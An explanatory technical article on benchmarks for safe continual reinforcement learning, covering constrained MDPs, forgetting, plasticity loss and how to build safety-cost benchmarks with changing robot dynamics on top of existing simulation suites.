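# Benchmarks for Controllers That Must Stay Safe While Adapting to Change

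## What these benchmarks test and the terms they need

A control benchmark is a simulated machine with a task and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare controllers, the programs that read the machine's sensors and set its motors. Most control benchmarks keep the machine the same throughout a run. A smaller and newer group changes the machine partway through and adds a safety constraint that the controller must satisfy while it learns to adapt. Researchers usually call this problem safe continual reinforcement learning.

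One benchmark uses the half-cheetah, a flat simulated robot with one front leg and one back leg that scores by running forward. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) put it through a series of injuries and repairs. The robot starts with both legs, loses the back leg, gets it back, loses the front leg, and later loses the back leg again. The same speed limit applies whichever legs the robot has.

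In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) observed in an earlier version of the experiment that the robot has to crawl when its back leg is missing. Its old gait no longer works, so the controller must find a new one. It must also keep the robot under the speed limit while it learns that gait. When the back leg goes missing a second time, the robot should start crawling almost immediately, because the controller has already learned how. Each of these demands is easy to meet if the others don't matter. For example, a robot can stay under the speed limit by lying still, and a controller can avoid forgetting old gaits if it stops learning.

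*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) introduced a trial-and-error algorithm that lets a damaged real robot find a way to compensate in under two minutes by searching a map of good behaviours it built before deployment. The half-cheetah benchmark combines this kind of adaptation with a speed limit that always applies and a recurrence of the same injury.

A *condition* is one fixed setting of the dynamics, task and constraint. For the same robot, one condition is "back leg missing, run forward, stay under the limit". Many papers call a condition a task, which is confusing when the robot's job never changes. A *phase* is a stretch of the run during which one condition holds, and a *change point* is the time step at which the condition changes. *Re-entry* is the return of a condition that the controller has met before, such as when the robot loses its back leg for the second time.

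### Reward, cost and changing conditions

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each time step the controller reads the *state* of the machine (for the half-cheetah, mostly joint angles and speeds), chooses an *action* (motor torques), and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go well. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

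A controller's experience is usually divided into *episodes*. In a simulated ant experiment in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), each episode starts from a standard state and ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the ant jumps too high. A phase of a million steps therefore holds at least a thousand episodes. The total reward over an episode is the *return*.

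The *simulator* is the physics program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. Failures in a simulator do no physical harm, and this has shaped the field. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out that reinforcement learning developed using simulators that permit millions of interactions, often with no safety constraint, while control engineers worked on physical plants and put stability and safety ahead of optimality. A benchmark builder who wants to test safety therefore has to add safety requirements deliberately.

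The standard mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, written (S, A, p, r): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and earlier history adds nothing. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is its expected discounted reward:

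$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r(s_i, a_i) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less.

A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function C and a limit d. *Cost* is a number given at each step, separate from reward, that records unsafe behaviour. On the half-cheetah it is 1 whenever the robot exceeds the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted cost has the same form as the value above, with C in place of r, and must not exceed d. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Because the constraint bounds an expectation, a policy can satisfy it and still have an occasional bad episode.

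In control theory, "cost" normally means negative reward, which the controller minimises. Vernade and colleagues use the word this way, with no special connection to safety. In benchmark practice, the *cost limit* is the largest cost per episode that the constraint allows. Benchmarks usually calculate that cost as a plain sum, whereas the formal definition discounts it. If γ is 0.99, a robot that speeds on every step of a 1,000-step episode has a plain cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost just under 100. A limit of 100 would therefore rule out this robot if it applied to the plain sum, but allow it if it applied to the discounted sum.

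Some algorithms subtract the cost from the reward instead of using a separate constraint. This fixes how much extra speed makes up for a violation, so a controller can offset violations by travelling farther. The benchmark still needs to record reward and cost separately, because the combined score doesn't show how the controller traded one for the other.

Finally, in a *non-stationary* Markov decision process, the transition probabilities and the reward depend on which condition holds, and the costs and limits may too. Coursey and colleagues kept the safety constraint fixed in their 2025 formulation and let it vary by condition in their 2026 one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a good reason to let it vary, arguing that a fixed safety specification can become obsolete as dynamics and operating context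 shift. For example, a speed that is safe for a robot with four good legs may not be safe with two.

### The formal problem

Coursey and colleagues put these pieces together. Write τ for the current condition, κ for any condition the controller has already trained on, and π*_κ for the optimal policy obtained in condition κ. At each stage of learning, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

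$$V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s)$$

subject to

$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \;\ge\; V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon \qquad \text{for every earlier condition } \kappa,$$

$$V_\pi^{C_j,(\kappa)}(s) \;\le\; d_j^{(\kappa)} \qquad \text{for every earlier condition and the current one, and every cost } j.$$

The controller must maximize return in the current condition while keeping return in every earlier condition within a tolerance ε of its best, and keeping cost within the limit in every condition met so far.

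Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the best policy for the intact robot earned 1,600 per episode, ε is 100, and the cost limit is 25 steps over the speed limit per episode. These numbers are invented. The robot then loses its back leg. The controller should now look for the policy that gets the injured robot furthest, among those that would still earn at least 1,500 with the leg restored and would exceed the speed limit on at most 25 steps per episode with either body.

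A few features of this statement matter to anyone building a benchmark on it.

In the retention requirement, "best" must mean the best result within the cost limit. Suppose the controller once earned 2,000 on the intact robot by speeding, and no policy within the limit earns more than 1,600. Then no policy can stay within 100 of 2,000 and also obey the limit.

The inequalities apply at every stage of learning, including the first moments after a change point. Tomashevskiy (2026), in the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, likewise says that the system should remain safe for its whole lifetime, including while it adjusts. But a controller that encounters a condition for the first time has no data from it, and without some prior knowledge it cannot guarantee anything about its cost there. The formula is therefore best read as a target, and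 a benchmark can measure how far a controller falls short of it and for how long.

Because π is a single policy whose only input is the state, it can't do well on both the intact and the injured robot if they need different actions for the same sensor readings and nothing in those readings shows which body the robot has. *Notification* is the information the benchmark gives the controller about a change, which can be nothing, the fact that a change happened, or what the change was. Coursey and colleagues assume that the controller is notified when conditions change, because they wanted to test continual learning and not a separate change detector.

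Finally, the formula covers every starting state and every earlier condition at once. An experiment samples episodes from a limited set of starting states and, unless it includes separate tests, retests the controller under an earlier condition only when that condition returns. A good score is therefore evidence only about the cases tested.

### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

The benchmarks require controllers to retain earlier skills because neural networks are bad at this. *Catastrophic forgetting* happens when learning from new experience damages useful abilities the network acquired earlier. For example, the half-cheetah's network uses the same weights for running and crawling. While the back leg is missing, every update improves crawling, and there are no rewards from the intact robot to keep the weights suited to running. After a thousand episodes, the network may no longer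 be able to produce the running gait.

Networks make the problem severe, but it also occurs without them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anand and Precup in which a learner that keeps its estimates in a plain table faces the same choice. It must either overwrite older estimates to track current conditions or preserve them and be less accurate now.

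Return can drop on re-entry without any forgetting, because the controller may still have the ability but fail to work out that it applies. Meinert and colleagues, following Kessler and colleagues, distinguish this failure from forgetting. Performance on old conditions can also fall sharply when training on a new one begins, then partly recover. This is called the stability gap, and tests that run only at the end of each phase can miss it. That omission is serious for a controller with a safety constraint, since a temporary lapse can still break the robot.

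*Loss of plasticity* is a different failure, in which the network becomes less able to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it first with image recognition, by training networks on a long sequence of two-way classification problems of constant difficulty, such as cats against houses. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early problems, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

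The next experiment used a simulated ant and changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, performed well until the first change and then got worse and worse. More worryingly, PPO also failed when friction was held constant for 50 million steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant. A benchmark that runs for many millions of steps can therefore show a decline that has little to do with its changes, and only a comparison run without changes can distinguish that decline from one the changes caused.

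Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this collapse by penalising large weights and continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units. But fixes that work for one kind of learning don't reliably work for another. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that plasticity loss is pervasive when conditions shift in on-policy learning, where the controller learns from data that its current policy has just collected. Several fixes from other settings failed there, and some did worse than no fix. All the algorithms that Coursey and colleagues compare are on-policy.

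Designers must trade off forgetting against plasticity loss. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on reinitialising networks, gives the usual account that strong stability makes a model resistant to new learning, while excessive plasticity makes it lose past knowledge. Meinert and colleagues note that a controller can appear stable by not updating, but it then gives up learning. It can also replay all past experience or keep a separate model for every condition, but these methods need ever more storage and computation. A benchmark that scores only retention will reward all three methods.

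A controller can also become less safe after a change, even if the safety rule stays the same. Coursey and colleagues trained a robot arm to do simple jobs without tipping a coffee mug. One safe learning algorithm tipped the mug more when the job changed, and again when it went back to a job it had already practised. The researchers interpreted this as forgetting the safety constraint. A controller's return on re-entry doesn't measure this forgetting, so retained safety has to be measured separately.

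### Three traditions with part of the answer

**Adaptive control** is the oldest approach to changing dynamics. In its best-known form, an engineer specifies a reference model of how the machine should respond, and the controller adjusts its own gains online to reduce the difference between the machine's response and the model's. Vernade and colleagues illustrate this on a system like a single joint, whose damping coefficient abruptly falls from 10 to 0.1. The gains change rapidly and the output keeps following its target. The method has proofs of stability under certain assumptions, chiefly that some setting of the gains would reproduce the reference behaviour. A missing leg violates this assumption, because no gain can make an absent joint follow its old path. Coursey and colleagues add that even the variants that need no model of the machine lack a memory mechanism, so they typically have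 to relearn dynamics they have encountered before.

The safety constraint in these benchmarks comes from **safe reinforcement learning**. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the branch of reinforcement learning that deals explicitly with safety constraints during learning and deployment. Most of its methods assume that the environment stays fixed. Some work drops this assumption, but Tomashevskiy's survey of that work explicitly excludes catastrophic forgetting from its scope.

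**Continual reinforcement learning** provides methods for retaining what a controller learned in earlier conditions. Some methods penalise changes to weights that mattered in those conditions, others replay stored experience, and others add new parts to the network. They aim to preserve performance on reward, and safety is rarely part of the problem. Meinert and colleagues list ten desirable properties for a continual learner. None is a limit on cost, though they include risk among the things a learner should weigh when comparing outcomes.

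In 2025, Coursey and colleagues tested one safe learning algorithm and one continual learning algorithm on the damaged half-cheetah. The safe algorithm kept its speed-limit violations small but lost return whenever an old condition came back, while the continual algorithm forgot less but did not account for the speed limit at all. In the 2026 paper, however, another safe algorithm with no special memory mechanism forgot no more than the continual method on the same robot.

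## How existing control suites differ and which to build on

Most people who build a control benchmark modify an existing suite, which is a collection of simulated machines and tasks with a common software interface. The usual starting point is the set of Gymnasium robots that run on the physics simulator MuJoCo, including the half-cheetah and the ant. Gymnasium is a Python library of reinforcement learning environments.

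Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, criticise such libraries as artificial settings where samples are unlimited and exploration is harmless. These features are an advantage for many research questions, but they become a problem when conditions change and violations during learning count.

### What the standard suite leaves out

The dynamics stay fixed for the whole run, so a controller can succeed by fitting one body very closely. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained controllers on four unmodified machines and then varied physical properties such as pole length or ground friction. In many cases the trained controller failed completely, and this could not have been predicted from its score on the original machine.

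Resets between episodes carry no penalty, even if a robot falls over 500 times during training. Resets can also make changes easier to handle. If a benchmark alters the robot's body only between episodes, the robot always starts with its new body in a safe pose. It never loses a leg while running at full speed, which may be the most dangerous moment of the run.

Researchers also tend to train a controller, switch off learning (and often the random variation in its actions that it uses to explore), and only then test it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that real systems have no separate training and evaluation environments, and they generally scored the policy as it learned. The difference matters a lot for safety because exploration causes violations. For example, a controller that normally runs just below a speed limit will often cross it once its motor commands include random variation.

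Finally, the usual score measures only the final policy. Two controllers that both end a run within the cost limit would get the same score, even if one broke the limit in 10 episodes after the robot lost a leg and the other broke it in 500. The score also depends partly on which condition came last, because the final policy trained on that condition most recently.

Several suites drop some of these conventions. Most of them add either a safety cost or a sequence of changes, but not both.

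### Suites with a cost but fixed dynamics

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to include violations during training in the evaluation. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes its 18 benchmark environments, in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without running into hazards. Nine more environments let researchers debug task performance separately from safety.

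Each environment keeps reward and cost separate. Ray and colleagues argue that a penalty inside the reward is a poor substitute for a separate cost, because nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the controller learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the controller may learn nothing. They also conjecture that constraints carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. A benchmark with changing conditions can test this by keeping the cost the same while the task or the robot's body changes.

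Safety Gym reports the final policy's return, whether that policy satisfies the constraint, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues want this kind of measure to cover everything the controller did, not just its behaviour in separate tests. This improves on the standard suite, but a single average doesn't show when the violations happened. In a run of 10 million steps, a robot that breaks the speed limit on all 10,000 steps after a change raises its cost rate by only 0.001.

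The layout of hazards and goals is random in every episode, but the layouts come from the same distribution throughout the run and the physics never changes. Once a controller has learned to steer around hazards in general, it can stop learning and still do well.

Ray and colleagues ran both algorithms that ignore the cost and algorithms that try to limit it, which let them check that good task performance didn't automatically produce safe behaviour. They were surprised to find that an algorithm designed to enforce the constraint at each update did worse than simpler methods that adjust a penalty on cost during training.

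OpenAI no longer develops Safety Gym, whose code repository is listed as an archive in SourcePulse's *safety-gym*. Its successor is Safety-Gymnasium. According to Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the original depended on mujoco-py, a link between Python and MuJoCo whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. The new suite uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command, and Ji and colleagues say a custom environment takes only about 100 lines of code. They added more robots, camera-based tasks, tasks with several controllers, and a pair of robot hands simulated on graphics processors. They also supplied SafePO, a library of 16 safe learning algorithms, which they tested on 54 environments.

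Safety-Gymnasium has two kinds of task that matter here, and both include a cost but keep the dynamics fixed. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves among obstacles and incurs a cost for events such as entering a hazardous area or knocking over a vase. Some of the obstacles move, but they follow the same rules for the whole run. In the velocity tasks, a MuJoCo robot earns reward for moving forward but has to respect a speed limit.

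The velocity tasks are easier. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, a 2023 paper on safe reinforcement learning, attributes this to the absence of obstacles and random elements, and adds that a high score doesn't depend only on high speed. All the algorithms in its comparison learned the tasks well. This makes the tasks poor for ranking algorithms but useful for measuring the effect of damage to the robot. If controllers do well on the intact robot and badly after it loses a leg, the injury is the likely cause. On a navigation task, it is harder to tell the effect of the injury from the effect of a difficult layout.

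Researchers still use the suite. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard constraints, tested algorithms on both navigation and velocity tasks with SafePO's default settings. Because the goal was controllers that almost never incur any cost, it set the cost limit to zero for every comparison algorithm that needed one. The same environments can therefore test soft or hard constraints, depending on the limit.

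A suite can include costs without scoring safety during learning. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, another collection of environments with costs, describes research on safe exploration during training as a possible use, but leaves it out of scope and evaluates algorithms on a constrained cost criterion instead. Anyone adding changes to the environments in a suite like this would have to replace the scoring as well as the dynamics.

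Safe-control-gym comes closer to what is needed. According to Ji and colleagues, it lets a user specify constraints and inject disturbances into a robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, such as its mass. Because a user can combine a constraint with an altered body in the same environment, it is a serious candidate for comparing learned controllers with those from control engineering. The user would still need to schedule the changes and the returns to earlier conditions.

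### Suites with changes but no separate cost

Continual learning researchers started from the opposite side and built sequences of tasks.

The best-known task sequence for robot control uses Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021) selects ten of these, including hammering, closing a faucet and putting an object on a shelf. The controller trains on each for a million steps. The full version, CW20, then repeats the ten tasks in the same order, so the controller returns to each one.

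The job and the reward change from task to task, but the arm stays the same. It always has the same four controls and the same 12 sensor readings, which give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects. The score is a success rate, and an attempt counts as a success if the object ends up close enough to its goal, even if the arm knocks over other objects on the way.

Wołczyk and colleagues were especially interested in *forward transfer*, or how much earlier learning speeds up the learning of something new. They thought the field had concentrated too much on forgetting. In their experiments, many methods limited forgetting fairly well but had poor forward transfer as a result. This matters for safety benchmarks too, because a controller that learns slowly after an injury may spend longer breaking the limit.

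A benchmark that copies Continual World's design would in effect announce each change to the controller and say exactly what it was. The 12 sensor readings don't reveal which job the arm is supposed to do, so the standard setup gives the controller a separate output layer for each job and selects the right one. The separate layers also mean that learning one job can't overwrite the output layer of another. A robot that has just lost a leg might have neither advantage.

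The other detail is what stored experience the controller may keep at a change point, which the benchmark's rules need to specify. Wołczyk and colleagues used a learning algorithm that keeps past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. When they trained a controller on a job and then trained it on the same job again, the benefit was sometimes surprisingly small. They traced most of this to emptying the buffer between rounds. A controller could therefore do badly after re-entry because the benchmark emptied its buffer, even if its network had forgotten little.

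Continual World also gives a good idea of how much computing time long sequences need. One CW20 run took about 100 hours on an eight-core machine without a graphics processor, and the researchers typically used 20 runs for each method, or about 2,000 machine-hours. They supply sequences of ten and three jobs for faster experiments, but these go through different jobs only once, so they don't include re-entry.

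*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) builds similar sequences from the video game Doom, where the controller receives only first-person images. Some sequences keep the same goal but change the world's appearance, the enemies and the obstacles. Others also change the goal, sometimes from hunting enemies to hiding from them. Each of the eight tasks lasts 200,000 training steps, and the 16-task versions repeat all eight.

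COOM has a testing procedure worth copying. After every 1,000 training steps, Tomilin and colleagues tested the controller on every task in the sequence for ten episodes each. A benchmark that does this can detect a loss of skill or safety under an earlier condition long before that condition returns. With eight tasks, though, each round of tests takes 80 episodes, so testing can use more simulation than training.

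Its scoring scale is also useful because it makes scores comparable between tasks as different as killing enemies and collecting health kits. For each task, 0 is the score of a controller acting at random, and 1 is the score of a reference controller, a standard learning algorithm trained on that task alone until it stopped improving.

In these results, a method that simply penalised changes to the network's weights showed essentially no forgetting on average, but its average forward transfer was −0.23, meaning it learned new tasks more slowly than a controller starting from scratch. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, forgot almost as little and had positive forward transfer of 0.13. A score for forgetting alone would have ranked the first method slightly higher. The results come from sequences that don't repeat any task, so they measure forgetting through separate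 tests and don't cover re-entry.

COOM has no safety cost. In its Floor is Lava task, for example, the score is how long the character stays alive, so stepping in lava affects the score only by shortening survival. A safety version would need to record each contact with lava separately, including those the character survives.

Salaorni and colleagues' suite simulates six practical systems: a dam, an elevator, a small electricity grid with a battery, a robot that picks up objects, currency trading and a water distribution network. They classify only the trading environment as non-stationary. The others can still have fluctuating demand, and the battery wears out, but none has a schedule of distinct conditions that come and go.

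This suite lacks separate safety limits, as its dam task shows. The controller releases water each day to meet demand, and the reward includes terms for avoiding overflows and shortages, so good service on ordinary days can make up for an overflow. Someone building a safety benchmark could remove the overflow term from the reward and set a separate limit on overflows.

The suite's comparisons are more directly useful. Salaorni and colleagues compared learned controllers with simple rules, such as releasing water according to a moving average of past demand. The learned controller for the dam avoided overflows much better than the rules. On the electricity grid, the learned controller earned more profit, but its results varied widely. Such rules need almost no computation, and comparing against them can show whether a complicated adaptive controller is worth having.

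Benchmarks also exist outside reinforcement learning. Researchers in fault-tolerant control use simulated aircraft and wind turbines with failing sensors or actuators, and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions test whether controllers can keep a simulated electricity grid operating. Anyone who wants realistic faults should look at these before inventing a fault schedule for a robot.

### The Real-World RL Suite had both parts

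In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind released a suite that offered safety constraints and changing dynamics in one codebase. They had earlier listed nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use, and the suite implements all of them except explaining a controller's decisions. It adds each difficulty through a *wrapper*, a layer of code between the controller and an existing simulation. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and use four machines: a cart that balances a pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid.

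**The constraints** are true-or-false checks at every time step. The cart has to stay within a section of track, keep its acceleration below a maximum, and keep the pole from rotating too fast when it is nearly upright. The walking robots have to stay upright and within limits on joint angles and speeds. The quadruped and humanoid also have limits on the force at their feet, and the humanoid has limits on impacts to its head and torso. A single setting adjusts all these limits, from 1 for the standard version down to 0 for a version that is probably impossible. Users can add their own constraints and choose whether the controller sees which ones it is satisfying.

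The main experiment on constraints used controllers that did not take the constraints into account, and only counted the violations. Violations increased as the limits tightened, and they clustered at particular moments, such as when the cart was swinging back and forth to lift the pole.

A further experiment put the constraints into the reward. At each step the controller received

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c,$$

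where $r_b$ is the ordinary task reward, $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step, and α sets the balance between them. As α rose, the controllers quickly began to take the constraints into account, but too high a value damaged their performance on the task. Neither experiment set a cost limit. They measured how often controllers broke the constraints and how reward traded off against them, without requiring any controller to comply.

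The user can vary physical properties such as the length or mass of the pole, the length of the walker's thigh or torso, joint damping, and ground friction. The user also chooses how many episodes pass between changes and how the value changes. It can stay constant, jump to a random value within a range, wander up and down, drift in one direction until it reaches a limit, or rise and fall repeatedly. It can also move steadily in one direction and then jump back to the start, which imitates a part wearing out and being replaced.

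These options cover gradual wear well but are less suited to a sequence of damage and repairs. With the random option and a gap of 100 episodes, each value would hold for 100 episodes and then change abruptly. But the values come from a continuous range, so the same one would almost never return. A builder who wants exact repeats would have to add a fixed list of values. The changes also happen only between episodes, so the machine never has to handle one mid-movement.

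Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two strong learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with these changes switched on, using four ranges of increasing width. For the pole, whose normal length is 1.0, the narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0. Wider ranges slowed learning on all four machines.

These experiments may not have tested adaptation. In the wear-and-replacement version, the value changed by a small, random positive amount after every episode. If those amounts were the absolute values of draws from the listed normal distributions, a full cycle took only about 12 to 17 of the 30,000 training episodes. Both algorithms also learned from large replay buffers that would have mixed data from many cycles. Under these conditions, a controller can do well with little adaptation to the current pole length, by learning one policy that works tolerably for every length in the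 range. This is usually called robustness. With 100 episodes between changes, the same cycle would last well over 1,000 episodes, leaving much more time to adapt.

**The combined challenge** applied many of the difficulties at once, at three levels. The easy level delayed actions and sensor readings by three steps and rewards by ten, added noise, made sensors occasionally fail or stick, added ten meaningless sensor readings, and varied one physical property over its narrowest range. Each of these changes alone left performance close to the best possible, but together they drastically reduced it. D4PG's average returns were as follows, on tasks where the maximum is about 1,000:

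| Level | Cart and pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added difficulty | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did no better on most of these, and on the humanoid it fell from 788 to about 1 at the easy level.

The combined challenge did not include the safety constraints. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe it in one place as emulating a system with all the challenges, but elsewhere they say it leaves out safety and the mixed reward, and neither their list of its components nor its published settings contain a constraint. So the best-known results from this suite concern changing dynamics without a constraint. They also can't show how much of the drop in performance came from the changing dynamics, because delays, noise and sensor failures were present too.

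A user could still run the missing experiment, because the software allows the constraints and the changes to be switched on together. The published example for loading the combined challenge also turns on logging of safety variables. However, the suite lacks a cost limit, a schedule with exact re-entry, and any record of how violations relate to the changes.

Building on the code itself would be hard, however. The project's repository, Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), was last updated in August 2020. One of its examples needs a version of TensorFlow from that period, and the examples look for a MuJoCo licence key by default. A separate listing, SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite*, also classes the project as inactive. But the suite's constraints and schedules are simple enough to rewrite for a newer simulator.

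Anyone who does so should check the published settings first. The listed normal value for the humanoid's joint damping is 0.1, but the easiest range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If that normal value is correct, the easiest range excludes the unmodified robot. The 2020 paper's formula for instability after learning has settled also contains an error. The text describes the share of episodes below a threshold, but the formula counts those at or above it.

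### Which base suits which question

The table compares the suites as their developers published them.

| Suite | What changes | Separate cost | Re-entry | Main scores | Upkeep or recent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks | Nothing | No | No | Return | In wide use |
| Safety Gym | Layout in each episode, fixed dynamics | Yes | No | Final return, final constraint satisfaction, cost rate over training | Archived |
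| Safety-Gymnasium | Layout in navigation tasks, fixed dynamics | Yes | No | Return and cost | In use in December 2025 |
| Continual World | Job, every million steps | No | Yes, in CW20 | Success rate, forgetting, forward transfer | Published 2021, check the repository |
| COOM | Appearance or goal, every 200,000 steps | No | Yes, in 16-task versions | Scaled success, forgetting, forward transfer | Published 2023, check the repository |
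| Gym4ReaL | Market conditions in the trading environment | No, penalties are in the reward | No schedule for it | Return compared with simple rules | Published 2025, check the repository |
| Real-World RL Suite | Physical properties, between episodes | True-or-false constraints without a cost limit | Approximate, with repeating schedules | Return and violation counts, mostly in separate experiments | No updates since August 2020 |

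The velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium are the best base for a first benchmark on injuries or other changes to a robot's body. They already define a safety cost, the software is relatively easy to modify, and SafePO supplies algorithms for comparison. The builder has to add the changes, which toolkits such as NS-Gym can help with. These tasks are fairly easy on an intact robot, so the builder should confirm that the changes make them hard enough to distinguish between controllers.

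The navigation tasks are good for testing how a robot avoids obstacles when its body changes, such as whether a robot with weak brakes learns to leave more room around hazards. Their random layouts stop a controller from memorising a route but also make results noisier, so the experiment will probably need more runs to detect the effect of a change.

If the job changes and the machine stays the same, Continual World is a better base. Its CW20 sequence already includes re-entry, and the builder can check a continual learning method against its published results before adding safety. The builder needs to add a cost function, as Coursey and colleagues did for Safe Continual World, and decide whether the controller should know which job it is doing. COOM is the equivalent choice for controllers that work from images, but it also needs a cost function.

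For gradual wear, the Real-World RL Suite has the most useful design. Its code is too old for a new project to depend on, but its schedules of changes and its constraints can be ported to a maintained simulator, with the changes slowed down so the controller has time to adapt. For a question about a particular industry, the dam or battery in Gym4ReaL may be more convincing than any walking robot. The main work in using Gym4ReaL is to separate safety from the reward and to write a schedule of changes that an operator of the real system would recognise as realistic.

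## Designing how the conditions change

After choosing a base suite, a builder has to decide how the suite's machines or tasks will change. These decisions limit what a run can measure. For example, if no condition returns, a single run can't show whether a controller still has an old skill when it needs that skill again.

### How a toolkit schedules changes

NS-Gym is a Python toolkit that adds changes to Gymnasium environments, including MuJoCo robots such as the half-cheetah. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, separate the timing of a change from its form. A *scheduler* returns true or false at each time step, which determines when a parameter changes. An *update function* determines how it changes. If θ_t is the parameter's value at step t, the two together define a rule

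$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, t).$$

This lets a builder keep the size of a change fixed and vary its timing, or the reverse.

The toolkit's worked example uses CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. The example makes the pole steadily heavier and lets gravity wander:

1. Create the ordinary CartPole environment.
2. Create one scheduler that fires at every step and another that fires every three steps.
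3. Give the first scheduler an update function that adds 0.1, and give the second a random walk.
4. Assign the first update function to the pole's mass and the second to gravity.
5. Put a wrapper around the environment and choose what the controller learns about the changes. The code on the package's page, NS-Gym's *ns gym*, sets `change_notification=True`, which turns on a flag for each change.
6. Request a stationary copy of the environment, in which the controller can plan.

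The pole starts with a mass of 0.1 and gains another 0.1 at each step, so it is twice as heavy after one step and 101 times as heavy after a hundred. This tests how well a controller keeps up with continual change. It can't test retention, because each mass lasts only one step and never returns.

To create a sequence of distinct conditions, a builder could write a scheduler that fires every million steps and an update function that goes through a fixed list of masses, such as 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1 again. The scheduler has to keep counting steps across episodes. In the published experiments, each episode starts again from the default mass.

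Those experiments use the changing environments only for testing. The controllers train and plan in stationary copies, and Keplinger and colleagues score them on reward alone. One of the six methods learns the new dynamics as it acts, but most of the results concern controllers that rely on old training or an old model in a new situation. A benchmark for safe continual learning has to measure safety as well as reward and let controllers keep learning throughout.

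### What changes, and by how much

For the half-cheetah, NS-Gym can change gravity, floor friction, joint damping, and the masses of the torso and each leg segment. None of these settings removes a leg, so an injury benchmark needs additional changes to the robot model.

It is usually best to start by changing only one parameter. In the CartPole example, if the pole's mass and gravity both change, either could have made the pole fall at step 300, and the score doesn't show which one did.

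The change also has to be large enough that the controller needs to adapt. A simple check is to take several controllers trained before the change, switch off their learning, and run them after it. NS-Gym has a measure for this called *ensemble regret*. Write Π for the set of old policies, N for the number of test episodes, and R_n(π, M) for the return of policy π in episode n of environment M. With M₀ as the environment before the change and M₁ as the one after it, the published formula amounts to

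$$\frac{1}{|\Pi|\,N}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[R_n(\pi, M_1) - R_n(\pi, M_0)\Big].$$

The paper's formula for ensemble regret has the wrong sign. Regret normally increases as performance gets worse, as it does in the paper's formula for ordinary regret. But if the old policies earned 500 before the change and 200 after it, the ensemble regret formula gives −300. Swapping the two terms would fix this, or the result could be called a change in return.

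The paper's pendulum results provide data for a worked example. Three learning algorithms trained on a pendulum with a mass of 1, and then had to keep a heavier one upright without any warning. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Algorithm | Mass 1 | Mass 1.5 | Mass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −153 | −236 | −321 |
| DDPG | −148 | −197 | −677 |
| A2C | −782 | −1,249 | −1,310 |

The average loss is about 200 points at a mass of 1.5 and 408 at a mass of 2. But A2C, which did badly even before the change, accounts for most of the average loss at 1.5. Without A2C, the averages are 66 and 348. The set of old policies should therefore include only those that had learned the original task.

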